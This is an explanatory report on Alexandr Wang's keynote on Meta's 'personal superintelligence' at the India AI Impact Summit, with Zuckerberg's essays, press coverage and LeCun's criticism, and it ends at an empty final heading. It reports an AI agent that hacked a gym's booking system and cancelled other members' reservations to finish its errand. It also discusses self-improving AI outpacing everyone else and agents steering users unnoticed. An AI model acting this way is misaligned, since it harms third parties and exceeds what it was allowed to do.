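# Alexandr Wang's "personal superintelligence" speech at the India AI Impact Summit, February 2026

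## Who is Alexandr Wang, and why was he speaking in New Delhi?

Alexandr Wang is the chief AI officer of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 19 February 2026, aged 29, he gave a ten-minute keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, an international meeting of governments, companies and researchers. He spoke about "personal superintelligence", Meta's name for very capable AI that knows an individual user and works towards that user's goals. He had been in the job for less than eight months, and the division he ran had not yet released a major AI model.

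An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer processes large amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. A large language model is one that works mainly with text. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access, while others release models with open weights, which anyone may download and run. An AI agent is a system, usually with such a model inside it, that plans and takes actions with tools such as a browser or an email account. An ordinary chatbot can suggest dentists, for example, while an agent can book the appointment. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A high score is weaker evidence of a model's ability if the developer tuned the model to the test.

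### From Los Alamos to Meta

Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where his parents worked as physicists at the national laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta’s $14 billion bet* (Goldman and Garfinkle, 2025), a Fortune article based on interviews with more than a dozen people close to him, is the fullest account of his career. Wang competed in national mathematics contests and left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after one year. In 2016, at 19, he founded Scale AI with Lucy Guo, a product designer. They had first planned to build a concierge service for doctors, but spent most of a summer looking for a better idea and settled on data labelling.

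Much of machine learning depends on people labelling data by hand. A model learns to recognise pedestrians, for example, from pictures in which a person has already marked them. Scale's first big customers were companies building self-driving cars, which needed to tell a pedestrian from a windblown plastic bag. Scale later hired tens of thousands of workers to sort and label data for language models, and it ran evaluations for the companies that built them. In 2019 it worked with OpenAI on some of the earliest experiments in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. A lawyer suing Scale over its labour practices put the number of contractors at about 60,000, and the US Department of Labor investigated the company's pay and worker classification from 2024 until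 May 2025.

Scale did not build leading models itself, and Wang presented it as a neutral supplier to everyone who did. "We're not out there developing a leading large language model," he told Fortune in 2024. He also courted politicians in Washington. In January 2025, Scale bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War".

Meta had been a Scale customer since 2019. Its own Llama models had open weights and many users among developers, but rivals kept overtaking them. Llama 4, released in April 2025, also fell behind, and critics accused Meta of rushing the release and inflating its benchmark results. Meta called the benchmark accusation "simply not true" and blamed early bugs for the model's uneven performance. That same month, Goldman and Garfinkle report, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approached Wang about working more closely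 together. Meta first proposed investing $5 billion, and in June it agreed to invest $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, in shares without voting rights. It was the largest outside investment Meta had ever made. Meta also agreed to buy at least $500 million of Scale's data a year for five years, according to a person familiar with the negotiations. Wang left to join Meta but stayed on as Scale's chairman. The deal ended Scale's neutrality, and news reports soon said that Google and OpenAI planned to stop using the company.

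On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Wang the company's first chief AI officer. Goldman (2025), who obtained the internal memo, reports in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that Zuckerberg described a company vision of "personal superintelligence for everyone", so the phrase Wang used in New Delhi was older than his work at the lab. Zuckerberg also named 11 researchers he had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the offers were rumoured to be worth $100 million. Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub and an investor in Scale, joined to run products alongside Wang.

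### Departures, and a public quarrel

The new division was unsettled from the start. In August 2025 Wang split it into four groups, for research, training, products and infrastructure, and Goldman's *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (2025) reported that Meta would close at least one team and expected to lose some executives. Observer's *Meta’s Controversial A.I. Chief Alexandr Wang Outlines His Superintelligence Playbook* (2026) described a wave of resignations among new recruits and long-serving staff within months of the lab's founding. Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive and one of the better-known losses, went to OpenAI after seven months, according to Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI*, a reprint of Murphy's Financial Times article *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge*.

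Wang does not deserve all the blame for this, because Meta already had a retention problem when it hired him. By that month, 11 of the 14 original Llama authors had left for competitors. The resignations of people who had only just arrived are harder to explain by that earlier problem.

His best-known critic is Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's fundamental research laboratory and guided the company's AI strategy for more than a decade. LeCun left in November 2025 to start his own company. In a Financial Times interview published around the new year, he called Wang "young" and "inexperienced". Most news reports quoted only those two words, but The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* gives more of the passage. LeCun granted that Wang "learns fast" and "knows what he doesn't know", but objected that he had no experience of research or of how researchers work. He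 also predicted that more people would leave Meta.

LeCun was hardly a neutral judge. Wang ran the group that built Meta's most advanced models, which technically made him LeCun's boss, and the two also disagreed about the technology. LeCun does not believe that ever larger language models will lead to superintelligence, and Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) presents that disagreement as central to his outburst. But other evidence supports his complaint about Wang's experience. When Goldman and Garfinkle asked a Meta AI researcher in June 2025 whether the company's scientists would accept Wang as their leader, the researcher said "Nope." Wang himself had always said that he was not a researcher.

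Wang replied in May 2026 on the podcast Core Memory. Business Insider's *Alexandr Wang wants AI's feuding leaders to take a chill pill* (2026) reported that he called hostility between AI leaders "unfortunate" and hoped it would fade. He said he had seen LeCun in India a few weeks after the remark, which would fit the week of the summit, and that LeCun had since congratulated the lab on its first model. He did not address the point about research experience, and Meta did so only indirectly. In the article that Ars Technica reprinted, the company said "Alex's record speaks for itself", citing the research team he had built and the model it had by then released. In the same article, Russ Salakhutdinov, a former vice president of AI research at Meta, defended Wang in almost LeCun's own words, saying he "knows what he doesn't know and he's willing to listen".

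None of that record was public in February. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta released the model on 8 April 2026. At the time of the summit, Meta's latest well-known models were from the ten-month-old Llama 4 generation, and two successors, codenamed Mango and Avocado, were due in the first half of the year.

In its results for 2025, Meta forecast capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, up 59% to 87% from the $72.2 billion that Observer gives for 2025. The forecast covers the whole company, and Meta attributed the growth to its "core business" as well as to the new lab. The range is therefore better read as an upper limit on what Meta meant to invest in AI that year, although Observer treats these sums as AI spending.

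### The summit

The India AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), delegates at Bletchley Park discussed the risks that the most advanced AI systems pose to humanity's survival, the agenda widened in Seoul and Paris, and by New Delhi the focus was on AI's practical effects. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by researchers who attended, calls the new theme diffusion, or getting AI into wide use, and describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Safety was still on the programme, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks.

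India emphasised that it was the first host from the Global South, a term used loosely for the lower- and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania. Many of these governments worry less about AI that is too powerful than about being shut out of it by cost, regulation or systems that do not suit their needs. The closing declaration reflected this concern, stating that AI's promise depends on all of humanity sharing the benefits (AI Impact Summit, 2026). By 21 February, 88 countries and organisations had endorsed it, including the United States and China, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The declaration is not binding. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, endorsed it for the United States but told the same summit that his government "totally" rejects global governance of AI. Kratsios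 had worked at Scale AI between Trump's two terms. Amnesty International dismissed the summit as "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections".

NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) reports more than 250,000 registrations for the summit, along with complaints of overcrowding and long queues. Brookings puts the number of people at 300,000. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) lists the leaders of India, Brazil, France and Spain among those present, along with the UN secretary-general and the chief executives of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. Few Chinese participants came because the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, cancelled at the last minute, and Bill Gates withdrew hours before his keynote on 19 February, the day Wang spoke.

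The companies also came to win business. Around the time of the summit, Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru, OpenAI opened one in Mumbai, and Google promised an AI hub in Visakhapatnam. Meta had the same reasons to send somebody senior. Wang gave the keynote and joined the heads of Google, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the leaders' plenary. According to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*, he talked there about helping small Indian businesses through WhatsApp.

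The day before the keynote, he also spoke publicly with Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the Bletchley Park summit as British prime minister. Business Today's *Enormous optimism in India vs anxiety in Western countries* (2026) reports that Sunak contrasted India's "enormous optimism and trust" towards AI with the anxiety he saw in the West, and argued that closing the gap was as much a job for policy as for engineering. He estimated that the large AI companies would spend 20 times as much that year as the United States had spent on the Manhattan Project.

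Wang was more technical than he would be the next day. He divided recent AI into three periods. From 2018 to 2024, progress came from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which adding computing power improved models at a predictable rate. Towards the end of 2024, developers turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and models began to reason through problems. Wang said the third period, "the era of recursive self-improvement", began at the end of 2025. In this period, AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. As evidence, he cited "dramatic speed-ups" he saw inside the industry and researchers who each got far more done, but he gave no figures for either.

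Wang called India "a very positive case study" and said it had more consumer AI startups than the United States. He had heard this at dinner the night before from Indian founders and venture capitalists.

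## What did Wang say in the keynote?

In the keynote, Wang talked about what people already do with Meta's AI, what it might do for them next and why they should trust the company with it. He left out the history of AI training that he had given Sunak the day before. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Alexandr Wang* (2026) gives the speech's length as 1,587 words in 574 seconds, or just over nine and a half minutes.

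That count comes from the fuller of two transcripts, neither of which is entirely reliable. Digital Watch generated its transcript automatically and warns that it is not an official record. The software broke up or repeated several sentences. In one line, Wang is "a student at MIT. where I am now the chief AI officer", and a remark about tumours becomes "The brain can also be used to detect and identify cancer tumors", which appears twice. There may also be wrong words that are harder to spot because the sentences still make sense.

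The Singju Post's *Alexandr Wang’s Remarks @ AI Impact Summit (Transcript)* (2026) has sensible versions of both lines, but its editors seem to have tidied Wang's English. In their text, Meta's tools help businesses reach customers "far more efficiently". Digital Watch and the news agency ANI, whose report ran as Lokmat Times' *Meta AI tools empower Indian creators, businesses* (2026), both have "way more efficiently". The Singju Post's text also stops about 600 words before the end, just as Wang raises the worry that Meta wants people hooked. The passages on incentives, testing and policy therefore depend on the machine transcript, although news reports quoted many of the same sentences. Meta advertised a public livestream, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta AI Chief to Deliver Keynote at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), and a recording of it would settle the doubtful wordings.

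### From Los Alamos to the new models

Wang opened with "Namaste" and then talked about his childhood in Los Alamos. He said his mother studies how plasma behaves inside stars and that the family discussed physics problems at dinner. Growing up there, he said, left him believing "that anything is possible, and that science should serve society", and he credited those two ideas with leading him to MIT, Scale AI and Meta. His list of the town's scientific work included supercomputing and vaccine research but not nuclear weapons.

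Wang introduced his employer, Meta, with the same two ideas. He said it was one of the few companies with the "resources, talent, and ambition" to advance AI at scale, and that it could bring the results to a great many people. He said three and a half billion people use at least one of Meta's apps every day, more than half a billion of them in India. Those figures include everyone who uses the apps, whether or not they use Meta's AI.

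He then said that Indian creators already use Meta's AI to translate Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook, into the viewer's language. He said small businesses set up WhatsApp agents "in 10 minutes on their phones" to talk to customers, and make ads with Meta's generative tools.

His other examples came from Indian organisations. I-STEM ("iSTEM" in both transcripts) built a voice-first system that converts textbooks into usable formats for people with disabilities and gives them careers guidance. Researchers at Ashoka University used SAM 3, a Meta model that picks out objects in images, to build OncoSeg, which outlines tumours and the organs at risk around them. Wang said it could do in seconds what takes hours by hand. He added that AgriPoint had applied the same technology to leaves to help farmers judge their crops' health.

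Wang then turned to language. Meta had recently released its Omnilingual models as open source, and he said they recognise speech in more than 1,600 languages and can adapt to a new one from a few audio samples. He said it was "not a fantasy" that real-time voice translation would cover every spoken language within a few years. He also said that Meta was providing datasets in 10 major Indian languages through AIKosh, the Indian government's platform for AI datasets and models. Both transcripts print AIKosh as "AI Coach".

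Wang mentioned wearable devices only once in the keynote, in the passage on translation: "Now build that into your glasses". He did not name a product or connect glasses with personal superintelligence. Zuckerberg had connected the two in his Meta letter *Personal Superintelligence*, where he expects glasses to become people's main computing devices. Wang said more about glasses at the leaders' plenary that afternoon, where, according to Digital Watch, he thanked Prime Minister Modi for visiting Meta's booth to see its Ray-Ban glasses and Be My Eyes, a service that describes the surroundings to blind people.

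Wang joked that his listeners were surely used to "grand but vague assertions" from big technology companies, but said Meta did not have to be vague because people were using its AI "right here, right now". He said Meta would release new models that year, "with the first coming in the next couple of months", and integrate them deeply with its products. He said the first would be good and that he thought Meta would be "pushing the frontier" later in the year.

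He did not name the models, give test results for them, or say whether they would have open weights. According to the Singju Post's introduction, he stressed "responsible, open-source technology", but he described only the Omnilingual models as open source.

### Personal superintelligence and the case for trusting Meta

About halfway through the keynote, Wang reached his main idea, personal superintelligence, which he described as "AI that knows you, your goals, your interests" and helps with whatever a person is focused on. He summed it up as "an extension of you so you can be you more". He said it could help someone follow a plan for diet, exercise and sleep, or organise an event by contacting venues and arranging invitations. It could also free up time for fishing, painting or travel, and help a user "show up as a better friend".

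He did not say when any of this would exist. Some other speakers that week gave estimates for advanced AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman thought early versions of "true superintelligence" might be a couple of years away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, might arrive within five years. Altman also warned about concentrated power, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned about economic disruption, but Wang mentioned neither in his keynote.

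Wang did address one danger closer to Meta's own reputation. He said some people would worry that companies like Meta want "to get you hooked and leave you passively staring at screens". He replied that "the whole point of personal superintelligence is the opposite", since it would help people be more active, pursue their goals and deepen their relationships. He offered no evidence for this and did not say how Meta would measure it.

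Wang expected listeners to doubt that Meta would act responsibly, and asked them to "take us at our incentives" rather than at its word. He argued that AI is a competitive business, and that because a personal AI would know its user intimately, people would not "hire us for the job" unless Meta behaved responsibly. If the AI were unsafe, insecure or unhelpful, they would stop using it, and Meta would lose customers and public trust to its rivals.

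Wang then described what Meta already does. It publishes evaluation benchmarks and data, along with model cards, which describe a model's intended use, test results and known limits. He said it was "looking at ways to share even more". Before a release, Meta uses risk assessments, large-scale evaluations, red teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and fine-tuning (further training to change a model's behaviour). After release, it can monitor aggregate trends in how people use AI in its apps to spot new risks. He added that Meta was working on how models "learn and apply principles", and on using AI in testing, but did not say which principles he meant.

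The last part of the speech was about governments. Wang said that governments and industry had to work together to provide access to the four "building blocks" of AI, "talent, energy, data, and compute". The transcript is garbled at this point, but the rest of the passage makes the meaning clear. He wanted "bold national AI strategies" and policies that encourage innovation, "not patchworks of inconsistent regulations", though he did not name any regulation he objected to. He also said that he did not want AI to be "one-size-fits-all" and that it should serve people's needs, "designed for the challenges and opportunities that are unique to India", to the Global South and to the rest of the world.

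He said that would happen only if the public and private sectors were "on the same side". He then returned to Los Alamos, saying that the world was "on the cusp of a moment where really anything is possible", and finished with "I hope you'll work with us."

### What he committed Meta to

Wang made few promises that anyone could later check. His three statements about the new models come closest, and only the first has a near deadline. "A couple of months" from 19 February falls in the second half of April.

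| What Wang said | What kind of statement it is | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| First new models "in the next couple of months" | A commitment with a deadline | A release by about late April 2026 |
| New models "deeply integrated with our products" | A commitment without a deadline | Whether Meta's apps run on them |
| "Pushing the frontier" as the year goes on | A prediction for 2026, softened by "I think" | Comparison with rivals' best models |
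| Voice translation for every spoken language "in a few years" | A forecast about technology, not tied to a Meta product | Nothing yet |
| Model cards, testing before release, datasets in 10 Indian languages | Descriptions of what Meta already does | Meta's published documents and AIKosh |
| Personal superintelligence | A vision without a date | No test that Wang gave |
| AI "designed for" India's challenges | A wish, dependent on cooperation with governments | No test that Wang gave |

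"Pushing the frontier" is the hardest of the three to judge. In the industry, the frontier usually means the most capable models at a given moment. A company could claim to be pushing it by leading on a single benchmark or by coming close to the leaders on many, and Wang did not say which he meant. "The first models will be good" is even vaguer, and probably served to keep expectations of the first release low.

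### What the press reported

Several news reports included a promise that is not in the transcripts. The news agency IANS reported that Meta's new models would "serve local needs in India and across Global South", in a story The Morung Express published as *New AI models tailored to address local needs in India, Global South* (2026). People Matters' *Locally designed AI key to inclusive growth, says Meta AI chief* went a little further and described the models as having "a strong focus" on those needs.

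The quotations in the two articles do not support this. When Wang announced the models, he spoke only of integrating them with Meta's products. The line about India's "challenges and opportunities" came about four minutes later, in the passage on policy, and was about "these amazing technologies", meaning AI in general. Meta's own models are presumably among those technologies, so the reports were not baseless. But Wang was expressing a wish, which he said could come true only if governments and companies worked together. A reader of the IANS story would have expected Meta to release a model made for India, and might later have blamed the company for breaking a promise Wang had not made.

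Other outlets avoided the mistake. ANI's quotation of the announcement mentioned only product integration. The Pioneer's *Meta’s Wang bats for bold strategies to unlock AI’s potential* quoted the wish for locally designed AI but did not mention new models, and neither did Business Today's article (2026) from the same day. Business Today published a video page the next day, *Meta’s AI Chief Unveils Vision For Personal Superintelligence And India-Focused Innovation* (2026). Its headline could suggest Indian models, but its text connects the upcoming releases only with Meta's products.

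Wang may not have said that "Trust, transparency and governance must move as fast as the models themselves", a sentence attributed to him in both FinTech BizNews' *Our Vision Is Personal Superintelligence* (2026) and AI Spectrum India (2026). It does not appear in Digital Watch's transcript. The closest remark there is "the governance around them has to keep pace", which comes well after the sentence that the two articles place directly before the quotation. The articles cover the same four keynotes in the same order and open with almost identical words, so they probably drew on a single press release and do not corroborate each other. The machine transcript could have dropped the sentence, but it seems more likely that a publicist paraphrased Wang.

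Smaller errors are common. People Matters and The Pioneer both quote Wang as calling for partnership in a "period of openness", where the transcript has the more natural "spirit of openness". Republic World's *From Talent To Data* (2026) says the Ashoka researchers used SAM 3 to train on more than a billion images. Wang had said that SAM 3 was trained on billions of images before the researchers used it.

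Benzinga (2026) made a more important cut when it dropped the words "passively staring" from the sentence about screens, leaving "get you hooked and leave you on screens". It also wrote that Meta's AI would free up time for "meaningful activities offline", but the word "offline" does not appear in the transcript. Wang contrasted passive people with active ones but did not promise that people would spend less time on screens. Somebody planning an event with an AI's help could be active in his sense while looking at a phone for hours.

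The outlets also led with different parts of the speech. ANI began with creators and small businesses, while The Pioneer and Republic World began with policy and the four building blocks. Benzinga, which writes for investors, began with screen addiction and gave a section to the argument from incentives. None of these reports quoted a critic or checked Wang's examples.

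## What does Meta mean by personal superintelligence, and is it superintelligence?

The phrase "personal superintelligence" contains two claims, one about whom the AI serves and one about how capable it is. In New Delhi, Wang talked almost entirely about whom it serves. Zuckerberg discussed both claims in more detail in a short letter of 30 July 2025 and a long essay of 10 August 2026.

### From the letter to the essay

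Meta published Zuckerberg's letter a month after he set up the new lab. He began it by reporting "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the open question was what to use it for. He expected the most useful kind to be one that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them", and said it would help people create things, have adventures and be better friends. He also warned of "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source.

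*'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he told investors to expect "a big year" for personal superintelligence. Wang took up the idea in New Delhi the next month. He kept the line about being a better friend but left out the self-improving systems and the warning about new dangers. He also gave a more everyday reason for wanting such an AI, saying that people would do more if they "had the time and headspace".

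Zuckerberg made the fullest case for personal superintelligence in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words. He had made much of the same argument in the Wall Street Journal two weeks earlier. The essay described the AI as a "personal agent" that works "24/7 on your behalf" on a person's health, career, finances, relationships and hobbies. He said his own agent monitors his sleep, watches him exercise, and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. He also promised everyone a tutor with "a PhD in every subject", tools for starting businesses and a part in scientific research.

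| Part of the idea | Letter, July 2025 | Speech, February 2026 | Essay, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the user | Knows people "deeply", partly through glasses that see and hear what they do | Knows "you, your goals, your interests" | Understands "everything you care about", with a private mode closed even to Meta |
| Whose goals | Whatever people value in their own lives | "Whatever you're focused on doing" | The user's, within legal and safety limits |
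| Availability | "Throughout the day", through glasses | "Wherever you are" | Around the clock, on any device |
| Distribution | Everyone, with no word on price | "Whoever you are", with no word on price | Free versions for billions, with an auction for extra computing |
| Ability | Superintelligence | Not specified beyond the name | "Beyond human capacity" |

Wang's AI would mostly do chores so that a user could go fishing, and give advice if asked. Zuckerberg also wants to free up time, but his agent takes a larger part in the activities themselves. Sherry Turkle, who founded an MIT programme on technology and the self, objected to this larger role when she spoke to Osmonbekov (2026) for *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*. She said the agent would "delegate things that other people savor", and asked what it did that a loving father couldn't do. In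 the baking example, father and daughter still do the baking, so her criticism fits the planning better, since some parents would also enjoy choosing the recipe.

### Would it be superintelligence?

In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This became the usual definition, and journalists still use much the same list. Goldman (2025) used it in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, published on the day of Zuckerberg's letter, although she called the term vague.

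Wang had used the word in this sense before he joined Meta. In March 2025 he published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They defined superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" and discussed how countries could avoid disaster while competing to build it. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that even people who don't think such AI threatens human survival should expect it to threaten the power of everyone who isn't developing it.

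Both definitions depend only on ability. A superintelligence could serve one person, a government or nobody, and an assistant of ordinary ability would not qualify, no matter how well it knew its user.

None of the examples in Wang's speech clearly needs superhuman ability. A good human assistant can organise an event, track its progress and remind the user of things they had forgotten. To do the same, an AI would need memory, access to the user's email and calendar, and enough reliability to complete dozens of steps without mistakes such as booking the wrong date. A human coach with some medical knowledge and a record of the user's habits can plan diet, exercise and sleep. Designing a treatment for one patient's rare disease might need superhuman ability, but Wang did not propose that.

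How much time a user gains for fishing depends on how much work the AI saves and how much it creates. If the user spends an hour instructing the agent and checking its work, the agent has to save more than an hour to be worth using, however clever it is. It also can't do physical chores such as laundry. Helping someone be a better friend is harder to classify. A birthday reminder takes only a calendar. Good advice about a quarrel takes social skill, which is on Bostrom's list, but people already get such advice from other people.

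Wang later made an argument that supports this reading of his examples. In a November 2026 post, covered in Prokerala's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026), he argued that AI's results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, had shown by December 2024 that raw intelligence was no longer the bottleneck. He said the contest's hardest problems were much harder intellectually than those that even the most advanced engineers and business people face day to day. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that what remained was "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". If Wang is right, AI was already intelligent enough for tasks such as planning a party more than a year before he spoke in New Delhi.

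The comparison has a weakness, because a contest problem contains all the information needed to solve it, whereas somebody planning a wedding has to find out, for example, that the bride's uncle uses a wheelchair. Finding that out takes good questions and knowledge of the family more than mathematical talent, so a personal AI's knowledge of its user may matter more than its intelligence.

An AI agent that is more capable than its task requires can harm other people, even on a simple errand. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* mentions an Australian man who asked his AI agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent did what he wanted, but it hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled other people's reservations.

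The name suits Zuckerberg's essay better than Wang's speech. In the essay, Zuckerberg expects AI to discover drugs and to test and refine scientific hypotheses over weeks or months. He calls invention the "primary purpose of superintelligence". An AI that could do this in every field would meet Bostrom's definition. The Muse agent, the consumer product Meta launched in September 2026, is much more modest.

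### Individuals or automation

Zuckerberg has defined personal superintelligence by contrast with his rivals' plans from the start. In the letter, he wrote that unnamed others in the industry wanted superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", with humanity then living on "a dole of its output". Meta would instead put the technology in people's hands, because he thought most progress had always come from individuals pursuing their own aspirations.

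By August 2026 he had turned this contrast into an economic argument. He wrote in Meta's essay that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so their success would shift power towards large institutions. He thought employment would hold up and might even grow if AI expanded what individuals could do at least as fast as it automated their jobs. He argued that computing power will always be limited, and that using it to replace workers makes less sense if people can use it to invent valuable things.

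The contrast has some basis in what the companies sell. Osmonbekov describes the agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as mainly for office work, and Meta's vision as more domestic. But the same model can do both kinds of work. An AI that finds venues and sends invitations for a user can do the same for a company that would otherwise have hired an event planner. Google's Gemini Spark, one of the office agents in Osmonbekov's comparison, drafts emails and manages calendars, tasks that someone organising a party also needs done.

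Zuckerberg expects small groups of people with personal agents to "run companies at significant scale". They could do that only if the agents did work that other companies pay employees to do. He predicts that there will be many more companies, each with fewer people, and more employment over time. He may be right, but giving each person an agent does not guarantee it, and people who lose their jobs to these smaller companies may not feel empowered by having agents of their own.

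Access might also be unequal. Zuckerberg promises free versions, but people who want more computing power would pay through a "dynamic auction mechanism". He says the auction would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". He does not give the rules, but auctions generally measure value by what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have. If a bank bids $1,000 for computing time and a student can afford $5, the bank gets it, even if the student needs it more. The auction also weakens his argument about jobs, because a company could outbid an inventor if it expected to save enough by cutting staff.

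Goldman made a different complaint in 2025, calling the mission "strangely small" compared with the billions Meta was spending. She wrote that Zuckerberg seemed to want people "to make better Reels", and asked whether the company shouldn't at least mention curing cancer. Zuckerberg did write in the essay that AI should help scientists cure or prevent all diseases much sooner than he had expected. Wang's speech is more open to her criticism, because its one example from cancer medicine was work by Ashoka University researchers who used a Meta model, not a personal AI.

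The spending has since grown. By October 2026 Meta expected capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year, according to Lichtenberg. That is about $40 for each of the three and a half billion people Wang said use Meta's apps every day. The money covers more than personal AI, but with that many users, even small uses could add up to a large business. An assistant that saved each person a few hours a year could be worth the cost, even if nobody used it to cure a disease.

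### The balance of power

Zuckerberg's main answer to fears about superintelligence is that no one should be the only one to have it. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in his essay and none of "advertising", Meta's main source of income.

He argues that because people want different things, a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others' and could not be benevolent to everyone. He would prefer many agents, each working for a different person or business and holding the others in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Likewise, he argues that one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, while AI in everybody's hands would help to repair every system.

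The lawyer example depends on the lawyers being about equally good. The outcome of a lawsuit can depend on how much better one side's lawyer is, and a rich litigant could use the auction to buy more computing. Still, a free superintelligent lawyer would greatly help somebody who can't afford a lawyer today. Biological weapons fit the argument less well, since a disease could spread before anyone had made a vaccine, no matter how many people had AI to help them. Zuckerberg admits that there are few historical precedents here. He wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster.

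He also raises what may be the hardest problem for his theory: an AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of the same electricity. Even with a fraction of the world's computing power, it could then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and other companies build enough capacity to keep up in self-improvement while committing "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

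Having most of the world's computing power would protect ordinary users only if their agents got the same improvements quickly. Suppose a self-improving system has 10% of the computing power and becomes 100 times as efficient, while everyone else's AI stays the same. It would then be about 11 times as powerful as all the others together (1,000 units against 90). Even with 1% of the computing power, it would draw level. Zuckerberg says AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, and that several labs might reach self-improvement at around the same time. But a system improving that fast could get far ahead in a few months.

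His theory also changes the meaning of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. For Zuckerberg, an aligned agent shares its user's goals and values, "not our company's". He reasons that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks unless it is aligned with them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, the problem will have been solved. But popularity is weak evidence of alignment, because users who would notice an agent booking the wrong venue may not notice it steering them towards one venue over another. Even an agent perfectly aligned with its user can harm other people, such as the gym's other members, whose classes it cancelled.

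Some critics reject the choice he offers between AI under central control and AI that Meta gives to everyone. The blogger Jeremy Daly calls it a "false choice", since governments could also require independent audits, make companies liable for harm, enforce privacy law and fund public research. All of these are compatible with wide access to AI. Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote a supporter of open-source AI who argued that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it had designed, even fully open ones. Relying on one company's model is also a technical weakness, because a billion agents built on it could all share the same flaw and so might be poor at checking one another. Zuckerberg partly answers this by saying there should be several leading labs whose models have different values.

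### LeCun's doubts at the summit

On the day of Wang's keynote, Yann LeCun told the same summit that superintelligence was a long way off. In a video on Dailymotion, an interviewer asks him whether humanity will create the smartest mind it has ever known "in our lifetime". LeCun, who was 65, replies, "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine." Shortly before, Altman had forecast that superintelligence would arrive much sooner, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026).

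Speaking at another Indian conference a few days later, he said superintelligence would certainly come, "But not through LLMs" (large language models), and that even the best of these could not match a cat's intelligence, ThePrint reported. He had explained his reasons at the summit. Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026) reports him saying that an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions, which language models cannot do, and that it therefore needs a "world model", an internal picture of how the world works. He also argued that all the public text on the internet contains less information than a child takes in through its senses in its first years, and too little to build human-like AI.

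If LeCun was right, even Wang's party planner might confirm two venues for the same night, because it could not foresee the consequences. Later events have weakened that part of his argument. By August 2026 OpenAI and Google both had agents that could carry out multi-step tasks, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. LeCun also complained that language models do not understand the physical world as a cat does, and neither development settles that question.

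LeCun and Wang agreed more about what AI should be for. LeCun hoped for an "amplifier for human intelligence" that would help people think and plan better. This is similar to Wang's "extension of you", though LeCun didn't call it superintelligence.

### Wang's warning in November

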